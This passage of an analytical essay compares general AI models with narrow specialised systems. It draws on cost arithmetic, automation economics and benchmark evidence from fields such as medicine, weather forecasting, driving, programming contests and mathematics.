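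Some failures might persist after all three changes. Ngo puts scientists who reshape their fields in the same class as chief executives, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on two unpublished machine learning research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases are a very small sample, but the pattern resembles *CEO-Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote elaborate programs to predict which customers would leave and still went bankrupt in one run out of three. In both studies, the model was better at carrying out tasks than at judging what the whole project needed.

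### Comparing a general manager with a narrow one

A shop with two employees differs from a large company in the ways that matter most to the argument. Luna did not have to handle disagreements between a finance director and a head of sales, or deal with factories, shareholders or foreign governments. A general model could fail at running a shop for reasons unrelated to strategy, or succeed and still be unable to run a larger business.

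Simulations can include more of a large company's work, but they reward only what their designers put in. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a tension between realism and ease of scoring, because real markets have no single right answer and simplifying them removes much of what makes business difficult. *CEO-Bench* has no tools for hiring or managing staff, although chief executives spend most of their week with other people. It also scores only the cash left at the end, so Claude Opus 4.8 came third among the models even though it had lost every customer by the middle of its best run.

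The software around a model also affects the result. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside their developers' coding tools, both did worse than in a much simpler set-up, possibly because those tools come with instructions meant for software engineering.

The most important gap in these trials is the lack of a serious narrow system built for the same job. All the agents were general models, and the only narrow competitors are the simple rules, which nobody has tried in a real shop. A loss in San Francisco is therefore no evidence that a general model was the wrong choice, since a narrow system might have lost more.

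A cheap first experiment would compare a narrow system with a general one in two simulators. Developers would train the narrow system from scratch on millions of simulated days in *CEO-Bench*, which would probably be enough for it to beat every general model there. They would then move both systems to a simulated company with different customers, products and competitors, and count how many days of practice the narrow system needed to catch up with the general one. If it needed very few, the general system's breadth would be worth little. If it needed another million, only a company with a simulator could train it.

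A more convincing experiment would use real branches of a retail chain. The chain would assign each branch at random to a human manager, a general model, or a set of narrow systems for prices, stock and staffing that had trained only on retail records. The two AI teams would have the same information and the same budget for adapting their systems to the chain. Suppose profit margins vary between branches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the chain wants to detect a difference of 3 points with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success. Each group would need

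2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 3)² ≈ 174

branches for a year. A large chain could manage that, whereas nobody could assign hundreds of large companies to different kinds of chief executive.

Results from months when something unusual happened, such as a new competitor opening next door or a change in the law, would be more informative than the average result. If Ngo is right, the narrow systems should do well in ordinary months, when past records are a good guide, and fall behind the general model in unusual ones. If they kept up in the unusual months too, that would be strong evidence against the need for breadth, at least in running a shop.

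## Costs and returns of one general system against many narrow ones

A retail chain that ran this experiment might find that the general model managed its branches better but still buy the narrow systems because they were cheaper. The premise about returns therefore depends on cost as well as performance.

Economists speak of *economies of scope* when supplying two products together costs less than supplying them separately. If C(a, b) is the cost of producing an amount *a* of one product and *b* of another, there are economies of scope when

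C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b)

A sheep farmer, for example, needs only one flock to sell both wool and meat.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied economies of scope to AI. They expected very large savings because the same language model can plan a holiday or check computer code for errors with only minor changes, but they didn't estimate the savings. Elsewhere in the paper, they defined economies of scope as one company being able to make several foundation models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could. A company that made only narrow systems might save money in the same way, because its systems could share engineers and computer chips. Large AI companies can therefore have economies of scope even if general models don't.

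Vipra and Korinek divide the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Training is a large fixed cost, estimated at $100 million or more for GPT-4. Each fine-tuned version adds a much smaller cost, and each use adds very little. The customer often covers part of the fine-tuning cost by supplying data it already has, as a hospital could with its treatment records.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A general model costs $1 billion to develop, $0.1 million to adapt to each task and $0.02 per use. A narrow system costs $5 million to develop for each task, but only $0.002 per use. For *n* tasks with *u* million uses each, the total costs in millions of dollars are

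General: 1,000 + n × (0.1 + 0.02u)

Narrow: n × (5 + 0.002u)

At 10 million uses per task, each task adds $0.3 million to the cost of the general model, while a narrow system costs $5.02 million. The general model saves $4.72 million per task, so it recovers its $1 billion development cost after about 212 tasks (1,000 ÷ 4.72). For only two tasks, it would cost about $1 billion, compared with about $10 million for two narrow systems.

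The general model also costs 1.8 cents more per use. Above about 272 million uses per task, the extra cost exceeds the $4.9 million it saves in setting up each task, so narrow systems are cheaper no matter how many tasks there are. A spam filter that checks billions of emails would be a good candidate for a narrow system.

Scarce data raises the cost of developing a narrow system. If collecting enough examples pushed that cost from $5 million to $50 million per task, the general model would be cheaper for 21 or more tasks. But a general model also needs some data for each task, and Barnett's transfer gap suggests that more pretraining can't always replace it. If the cost of adapting the general model to each task also rose, from $0.1 million to $10 million, the general model would need at least 26 tasks to be cheaper. In Ngo's extreme case, nobody can build the narrow system at any price,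 so the general model is worth building if customers will pay more for the work than it costs.

### Competition and prices

The example assumes only one company develops a general model. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, partly because each rival that trains a similar model pays the same fixed cost. If five developers each spent $1 billion and shared the customers, general models would not become cheaper overall until the market had 1,060 tasks.

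The market has since become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five. Prices per token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The paper identifies a turning point in May 2024, after which competition, rather than technology, drove the acceleration in price declines.

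Customers therefore receive much of the saving from generality, and a developer can cut its customers' costs without recovering its own. Developers charge more for models that cost more to train, but not in proportion. The relationship estimated in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* implies that a model that costs twice as much to train sells for about 35% more per token. A developer would probably have to sell a great deal of the more expensive model to make training it worthwhile.

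Falling running costs favour general models over narrow ones. If both running costs in the example fell tenfold, the general model would cost only 0.18 cents more per use, and a narrow system would need about 2.7 billion uses to pay for itself. But a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price per task, because models that reason at length use many more tokens.

Development costs also vary widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese firms, and attributes it to model design rather than cheaper computing. If a developer could build an equally good general model for 1/63 of $1 billion, or about $16 million, four tasks would be enough to justify the cost. Assuming equal quality is generous, because cheaper models may be less capable.

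### Training general systems and deploying narrow ones

A developer can also combine the two approaches through *distillation*, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one, often on one kind of task. Suppose distilling the general model costs $0.5 million per task and the distilled model is as cheap to run as a narrow system. At 10 million uses per task, distillation costs less than building narrow systems if there are at least 223 tasks. It costs less than using the general model directly if each task has more than about 22 million uses, because the saving of 1.8 cents per use then exceeds the extra $0.4 million in set-up cost.

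The table gives the total cost for 500 tasks, in millions of dollars.

| Uses per task | General model used directly | General model distilled for each task | Narrow systems built separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,060 | 1,251 | 2,501 |
| 10 million | 1,150 | 1,260 | 2,510 |
| 100 million | 2,050 | 1,350 | 2,600 |
| 300 million | 4,050 | 1,550 | 2,800 |

Developers may therefore train general systems but deploy narrow ones, as Garfinkel noted in his example of Shakespeare's sonnets. In that case, the incentive argument would be right about what developers build, but narrow systems might still perform most tasks. A developer could also distil narrow models for only the most common tasks and use the general model for the rest.

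Distillation requires a general model that already does the task well enough to be worth copying, so it isn't a shortcut to an automated chief executive. Distillation also makes it harder for the general model's developer to profit. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an openly available model trained on a closed model's output. If rivals can copy a general model's skill at each profitable task, they get the savings from generality without spending the $1 billion.

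### Tasks nobody planned for

In 2020, OpenAI compared GPT-3, its new language model, with the best existing systems on a range of language tests. One proposal that year was to add up what those systems had cost to produce and compare the total with the cost of GPT-3. If GPT-3 was cheaper for the same work, the market would probably favour general systems for language tasks.

Comparing the cost of GPT-3 with that of narrow systems would have been difficult. GPT-3 did worse than the best systems on many of the tests, so researchers would have had to put a price on the difference in quality. Some of its competitors were also fine-tuned versions of pretrained models such as Google's BERT, so their cost already included some general training. Today, researchers would struggle even to find the costs, because OpenAI stopped publishing even the size of its models when it released GPT-4.

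The proposal also covered ease of use. A programmer has to learn a specialised translation system's commands to use it, whereas GPT-3 accepted requests in ordinary English. Garfinkel had not considered this before, but agreed that it mattered for GPT-3. He added that general systems are useful when people don't know which tasks will come up, and when building, finding or switching to a new narrow system is slow or expensive.

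Suppose a company thinks 50 new tasks might come up next year, each with a 10% chance. At the earlier prices, building a narrow system for each would cost $250 million, although the company would expect to use only five. It could wait and build those five for $25 million, but would have to manage without them while they were being built. Adapting a general model to five tasks would cost $0.5 million.

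The same advantage is even clearer for small tasks. A narrow system that people use 10,000 times costs about $500 per use. Someone may need to know only once whether a landlord's letter is lawful. Nobody would build a system for that one letter, but a general model can check it for a few cents.

If Drexler's automated development service became good enough, a company could order a narrow system whenever it needed one. Garfinkel wasn't sure whether this would work in the long run, and the service would still have too little data on rare jobs.

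Generality also makes testing more expensive. The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that developers can write a set of tests for a system that does a few tasks, but it is unclear how they would test one that is supposed to do anything. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new version. The post adds that most companies use simple models because no competent data scientist would choose a complicated one where a simple one would do. But it also says that a small improvement in a software product can be worth a lot of extra spending, since the best search engine, for example, might be 100 times more profitable than the second best.

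### Why the last part of a job may be worth most

A system that can do nearly all of a job may be worth much more than one that can do half of it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so total output can't exceed that of the scarcest task. The paper calls such tasks "weak links".

Their formula contains a number, σ, for how easily one task can substitute for another. With ten tasks and σ = 0.5, a value chosen here for simplicity, it becomes

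Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

where Y is total output and Y₁ to Y₁₀ are the amounts of each task. If every amount is 1, total output is 0.1. If machines make five of the tasks unlimited, output doubles to 0.2. If they make nine unlimited, it rises to 1, ten times the original level. Automating the next four tasks therefore adds eight times as much output as automating the first five.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Productivity here means output relative to all inputs. This suggests that automating more tasks has mattered much more than improving machines at a fixed set. The figure is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses automated each year,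 a step they call "heroic".

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the same reasoning to conclude that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so even unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. An AI system that was perfect at programming but useless at everything else would therefore be less valuable than it sounds.

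A company has a more immediate reason to automate the last task in a job, because it can then stop paying the worker. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the company keeps paying that person, but if this is the only task left, automating it saves the whole wage. This applies strongly to a chief executive, since a company needs one whether the job takes 60 hours a week or six. Tools that do half the job may improve the executive's decisions, but the company still has to pay the salary.

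An AI system that covers neighbouring tasks also needs less checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work that consists of steps in a fixed order. If AI does several steps in a row, a person can check just the final result instead of every step. The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings.

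Suppose a job has five steps, each check takes ten minutes, and after a failed check the AI starts that run of steps again. The AI succeeds 95% of the time at four of the steps, but only 40% of the time at the third, which a person can do in 20 minutes. Taken alone, the third step should go to the person, because the AI would need an average of 25 minutes of checking. But this splits the AI's work into two runs that each need a check:

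10 ÷ 0.95² + 20 + 10 ÷ 0.95² ≈ 42 minutes

If the AI does all five steps, the expected human time is

10 ÷ (0.95⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 31 minutes

The company does better by giving the AI the step the AI is bad at. The company would lose this advantage with a narrow system that excels at four steps but can't attempt the third.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use AI. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer steps when the suitable steps were scattered. For part of the study, they had to use a language model to put an occupation's tasks in order, but they found the same pattern in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

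Learning on the job may strengthen the effect. *Workflows and Automation* presents a model in which doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a group adds little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. Output rises further if machines also learn by doing and can handle a wider range of tasks than any one person. That gain would come specifically from generality, although the result is theoretical.

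### When half a job is enough

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that partial automation can also be very valuable. In its model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker has a fixed number of hours and does each task better with more time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better.

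If a worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* does *n* tasks, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. After machines take over *k* of the tasks at quality θ, it is

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose there are ten tasks, *ah* is 10 so that output starts at 1, and the machine only matches the worker's original quality (θ = 1). Automating five tasks raises output to 32, because the worker does each of the other five twice as well. Automating nine raises output to only 10, and automating all ten leaves it at 1, though the company no longer pays a wage. Automating nine tasks produces more than automating five only if the machine is at least 34% better than the worker originally was.

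These numbers exaggerate the effect, since spending ten times as long on a speech doesn't make it ten times better. But they show that complementary tasks don't always favour full automation. If an AI system is mediocre at judging people, a company may earn more by using it for paperwork so that its chief executive has more time with staff. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may need to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve gradually. That favours suppliers that can automate all of those tasks.

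The return on automating more of a job also depends on demand. If a law firm's clients want only a fixed amount of legal work, automating 90% of it saves at most 1.8 times as much labour as automating 50%. The tenfold increase in output that the weak-links formula produced would be worth little, because nobody would buy the extra work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers both this possibility and a more hopeful one, in which lower prices and better service bring in new clients.

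Tasks may not be complementary. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), whether they are depends on how much a company knows about which tasks its workers prefer. If it knows a lot, automating one task makes the others cheaper to complete, so they act as substitutes, but if it knows little, automating one can make the others more expensive. The last few tasks may also be unusually hard to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) supports partial automation, in which AI handles a concentrated group of subtasks while people do complementary work. It counts the cost of fitting AI into a business as well as the cost of the model.

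All these models concern how much of a job machines cover. A set of narrow systems could also cover nearly all of a job if coordinating them cost little enough. A general system has the advantage mainly on the small, odd tasks between the main ones, which nobody would spend $5 million to automate.

### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chip-maker NVIDIA, argues that companies use large general models far too often. An AI agent may call a language model hundreds of times to fill in the same form or choose from the same list of tools. The researchers think small models (in 2025, mostly those with fewer than 10 billion parameters) can do most of this work. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

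One proposal is to start with a large model and record what it does. Once a company has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it removes sensitive data, groups the requests into recurring tasks and fine-tunes a small model for each, possibly by training it to imitate the large one. The company then keeps collecting data and retraining. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

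NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells chips for running models of every size. The paper cites NVIDIA's own small models and software as evidence, although it states that the views are the researchers' own. The procedure also involves training general systems and deploying narrow ones, because a large model does the work first and supplies the examples. It suits form-filling much better than running a company, which produces too few examples.

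The researchers accept that running many specialised models could be expensive, because it is harder to keep each model's hardware busy. If a small model is 20 times cheaper to run at full capacity, but its hardware is busy only one-twentieth as much of the time, the saving disappears. They consider the question unsettled, but expect better software to help.

*LLMRank* (2025) gives some support for using small models. On a benchmark that compares 11 language models, those with fewer than 20 billion parameters were the best choice for 52.8% of the prompts. However, the models are old, and most of the prompts are multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems. The figure also assumes that the best model for each prompt is known in advance, whereas a company has to guess before it sends the request. The small models that won were also general, including a 7-billion-parameter chatbot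 that could attempt any of the questions.

### What customers run

Price alone does not determine which models companies use, or they would be moving their work to small specialised ones. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use hundreds of models, some of them free. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most expensive, processed the most input, at about 55 million prompt tokens a day. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the most output.

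In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, grew to about a third of use by late 2025. The leading ones, such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's, are general too, so this growth does not by itself show a shift to narrow systems. The researchers work for OpenRouter, which profits from customers who use many models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter's records leave out the small models that companies run on their own computers, so they probably understate the use of specialised systems.

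For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, mostly leading ones from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 70% relied on existing models without further training. The sample came partly from the researchers' professional networks, so these figures may not hold for all companies.

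Teams that used the expensive models said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts the models helped. In the earlier example, the general model costs an extra 1.8 cents per use, but saving a doctor who earns $100 an hour just one minute of correcting mistakes is worth $1.67. A narrow system would have to be almost as good as the general one for its lower price to matter.

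Most of the exceptions are also consistent with this reasoning about costs. One team had so many infrastructure maintenance requests that a closed model would have been too expensive, so it fine-tuned an open model and ran it on hardware the company already owned. Another sent simple subtasks to small models and difficult ones to a large model. Three teams paired specialised chemistry models with general ones. Across the survey, 59% of systems used more than one model.

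Some teams used several models out of necessity. They had built their instructions and tests around one version of a general model, and these stopped working with the next, so the teams had to keep paying for the old version while they adapted to the new one.

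## Where narrow systems lead and where general ones have replaced them

Teams that build AI agents mostly choose general models, but many of AI's best-known successes came from systems that can do only one thing. Ngo's examples in 2021 were chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and predicting the shapes of proteins. Go required more flexible learning than chess, but the programs that beat the best human players were still far from able to do anything else. He expected the pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many other white-collar jobs.

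General systems have replaced narrow ones in some fields but not in others. The reasons are hard to isolate because comparisons rarely hold other factors constant. The general model is usually newer and larger, and usually took far more computing power to develop.

### Proteins, weather and driving

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict these shapes from about 170,000 examples in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had filled over roughly 50 years. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins attach to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. On a standard test with drug-like molecules, it was right about 76% of the time, compared with about 52% for the conventional program Vina, even though Vina was given the protein's known structure. In February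 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a system that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a test of unfamiliar cases. Isomorphic has published little about how the system works, so outsiders can't easily check this claim.

AlphaFold 3 uses techniques from language models and image generators, but it didn't learn from their text or pictures. It is broader than its predecessors, and it outperformed programs that specialise in a single kind of interaction, such as proteins with DNA. Breadth therefore helped within biology, but the system didn't need unrelated abilities such as writing emails.

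In weather forecasting, DeepMind's GenCast (2024) was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Each measure covered one quantity, such as temperature or wind speed, at a given altitude and number of days ahead. Google says that WeatherNext 2, which it released in November 2025, beats its previous model on 99.9% of such measures. GenCast's success depended on decades of conventional forecasting, because it learned from 40 years of records that the European Centre had made by combining observations with a physics-based model.

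Some AI weather systems are pretrained, but on data from their own field. Microsoft pretrained Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. Most tests compare these systems with physics-based programs rather than general AI models. A language model can retrieve tomorrow's forecast from a weather system, but it has no obvious way to calculate millions of temperatures and pressures around the globe itself.

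Driving is less clearly a narrow success. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, studied 56.7 million miles driven by its cars without a human at the wheel and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The study is Waymo's own, and the cars drive only in areas the company has chosen. Most of their training data comes from Waymo's fleet and from simulation.

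In 2024 Waymo tested EMMA, a research system built on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA planned routes, detected other road users and mapped the road, and it did better when trained on all three tasks together. But it could handle only a few camera frames at a time, couldn't use laser sensors and was expensive to run. The design Waymo described in December 2025 is a compromise. One part combines sensor data and reacts quickly, while a slower part, fine-tuned from Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle that a driver should not try to pass, even though the road beside it is clear. Few cars have encountered that situation, so Waymo is using a general model specifically where its driving data is scarce, as one would expect from the incentive argument.

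### Translation and finance

General models have largely replaced narrow systems in translation. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for 9 of 11 language pairs. One of its strongest specialised rivals, Unbabel's Tower, was itself a fine-tuned language model.

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of about half financial documents and half general text. It published the results in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a comparison later that year by Li and colleagues, BloombergGPT scored 43% on questions that required calculations from company reports, and GPT-4 scored 76%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial agreements, scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57, but a much simpler statistical program trained on similar agreements scored about 83.

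GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT in calculation shows that a company can spend heavily on a specialised model and find that a larger general one has already overtaken it. It doesn't show that general data is better than financial data, because training GPT-4 probably took around 100 times as much computing power as training BloombergGPT.

### Medicine

When language models were small, training them mainly on medical text gave them an advantage. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning* (2023) attributes this to the limited size and computing power of the first foundation models. Larger general models then did much better on medical questions without such pretraining, and ChatGPT-3.5 came close to the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam.

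In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters beat general Llama 2 models of the same size on every test of clinical reasoning, but GPT-4 beat them all. Specialisation therefore helped at a given size, but not enough to match a more capable general model. On one test of understanding text about diseases, however, GPT-4 scored 71.3 and the best existing system scored 90.0.

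Medical images have been harder for general models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 95.2% of practice questions for the US licensing exam but only 52% to 64% of questions about mammograms. Specialised systems exceed 80% on mammograms. GPT-5 had no examples or extra training for these tests, and newer general models may do better.

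*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that Google's MedGemma, a medical version of the company's general model Gemma 3, beat much larger general models on medical images while losing little of Gemma 3's general ability. The smallest version needed 1/500 of the computation of the most compute-intensive model in the comparison.

MedGemma's advantage is smaller on text tasks. On *PsychiatryBench*, it averaged 78.5%, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%. It was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on planning a patient's care and 87.7% on sequences of related questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The models differed in age and scale, so this isn't evidence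 that medical fine-tuning is useless.

A very small system can outperform a much larger one when the task depends on local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that sorts patients' requests by what they need. It beat both a general language model with 7 billion parameters and a medical language model. The comparison was uneven because only the small model had trained on the hospital's own data, but a model can't learn a hospital's system for sorting requests from medical textbooks.

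The most heated dispute concerns OpenEvidence, an AI product that many American doctors use to look up treatments and research. Two studies in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about it. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes one by Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone, who found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and its rival, UpToDate Expert AI. The team first used 500 questions from two standard tests and had AI models judge the responses. After reviewers objected that the general models may have trained on the answers, the team added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, and three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each response.

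*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written each one. The table shows how often physicians preferred each system's answers for accuracy, minus how often they preferred the other system's.

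| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that won. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Doctors may take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

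Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted finished it. GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because its answers were usually shorter, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence's lead shrank to 14.1 points on HealthBench, a separate set of questions. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU researchers of a conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system for a medical AI of their own, but Oermann stands by the study.

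A medical product can win a comparison without being a narrow system. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tests Doctorina, a diagnostic product made of several agents, nearly all of which run on OpenAI's general models o3 and GPT-5 or smaller versions of them.

### Competitive programming

Programming contests offer the closest look at specialisation, because OpenAI built a specialised system and a more general one within a few months of each other. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1, a general reasoning model, had a rating of 1673 on the contest site CodeForces. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and the rating rose to 1807. Engineers then wrote a strategy for choosing among thousands of attempted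 solutions, partly by running them on test inputs that the model had made up. This strategy raised the rating to 2214 and accounted for three quarters of the total gain.

OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 2724 without that strategy. With the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi had scored 213 on the 2024 IOI problems, while o3 scored 395.64, above the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal. o3 had developed some tactics of its own during training. For difficult problems, it often wrote a slow but simple program and checked that its faster solution gave the same answers.

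But o3 also had much more computing power in training, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from that. And o1-ioi was a fine-tuned general model, not a narrow system built from scratch. The result is strong evidence that learned tactics can beat hand-written ones, but weaker evidence for general systems, since a model trained only on programming might have learned the same tactics with the same computing power.

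A specialised system from NVIDIA has since scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The system ran during the contest with the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but unofficially and on up to 760 of NVIDIA's chips.

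NVIDIA built it by fine-tuning a general model. Ficek and colleagues also tested models on the 2025 problems with a single attempt. Each of these models uses only some of its parameters at a time.

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Score with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, general | 3 billion | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, specialised | 3 billion | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general | 55 billion | 45.5% |
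| Nemotron-3-Ultra, specialised | 55 billion | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, general | – | 66.0% |

The specialised small model slightly outscored the general version of a model that uses 18 times as many parameters. But the specialised Ultra model was trained on solutions generated by GLM-5.2, an openly available general model, and still scored lower than GLM-5.2.

The winning score came largely from repeated attempts. In each of the first four rounds, the system wrote 200 solutions to a problem, submitted ten and used the resulting scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 solutions and chose among them differently. In five later runs without that change or the other adjustments for the contest, the system averaged 521.7, which still beats the best human. Ficek and colleagues don't report how GLM-5.2 would have done on the 2026 problems with the same number of attempts, so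 the general model might have won.

### Mathematics

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

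A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35, according to graders OpenAI had recruited.

Neither company published how much computing power it used, and the problems were different from those of 2024. The systems also mixed narrow and general approaches. DeepMind had used Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and Google gave Deep Think extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

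Specialised systems are still useful for checking proofs. In January 2026 the general model GPT-5.2 helped solve an open problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a system the company Harmonic built for formal proofs, translated the argument into Lean. General models have since gone considerably further in research mathematics.

### How Ngo's expectations turned out

In 2020 Ngo expected task-specific training to produce superhuman driving before more general methods did. If Waymo's crash figures are right, it has, at least in the places where its cars operate. The system now makes some use of Gemini, but Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver before it adopted that design.

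His suggestion that the same method might automate most of medicine, law and mathematics was more tentative, and the evidence from medicine doesn't yet support it. Narrow systems read certain scans well, but nobody has automated most of a doctor's work by any method. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that leading language models can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but mostly in simulated cases. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a test of 21 general models on 29 published cases. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but when they had to list the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, every model failed to give an appropriate list more than 80% of the time.

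Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, worked with OpenAI on a model trained on case law. In May 2025, Harvey announced that seven general models outperformed its original system on its own test of legal work, and it began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well.

Ngo was right that AI would learn mathematics through large amounts of training with a clear score. He was less right about what kind of system would be trained this way. The leading models were trained on mathematics after broad pretraining, so both of his approaches contributed. The same is true of programming, which makes his 2021 forecast hard to judge. A model that wins a programming contest can also translate a contract and discuss a diagnosis, so it is far more general than a chess program. It may still be much less general than people once thought winning such a contest would require.

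### What predicts the winner

All these fields have plenty of data, and most have a clear way to score results. Narrow systems need both, but general models can train on the same data and scores, so these conditions don't predict which kind of system will lead. The type of input and the limits on speed and cost are better predictors.

| Field | Clear score | Inputs unlike text | Tight limits on speed or cost | What leads |
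|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| Driving | Partly | Yes | Yes | Narrow, with help from a general model |
| Reading mammograms | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow |
| Sorting a hospital's requests | Yes | No | Yes | Narrow |
| Translation | Partly | No | Sometimes | General |
| Competitive programming | Yes | No | No | General, or a specialised version of a general model |
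| Mathematics | Yes | No | No | General |
| Answering doctors' questions | No | No | No | Disputed |

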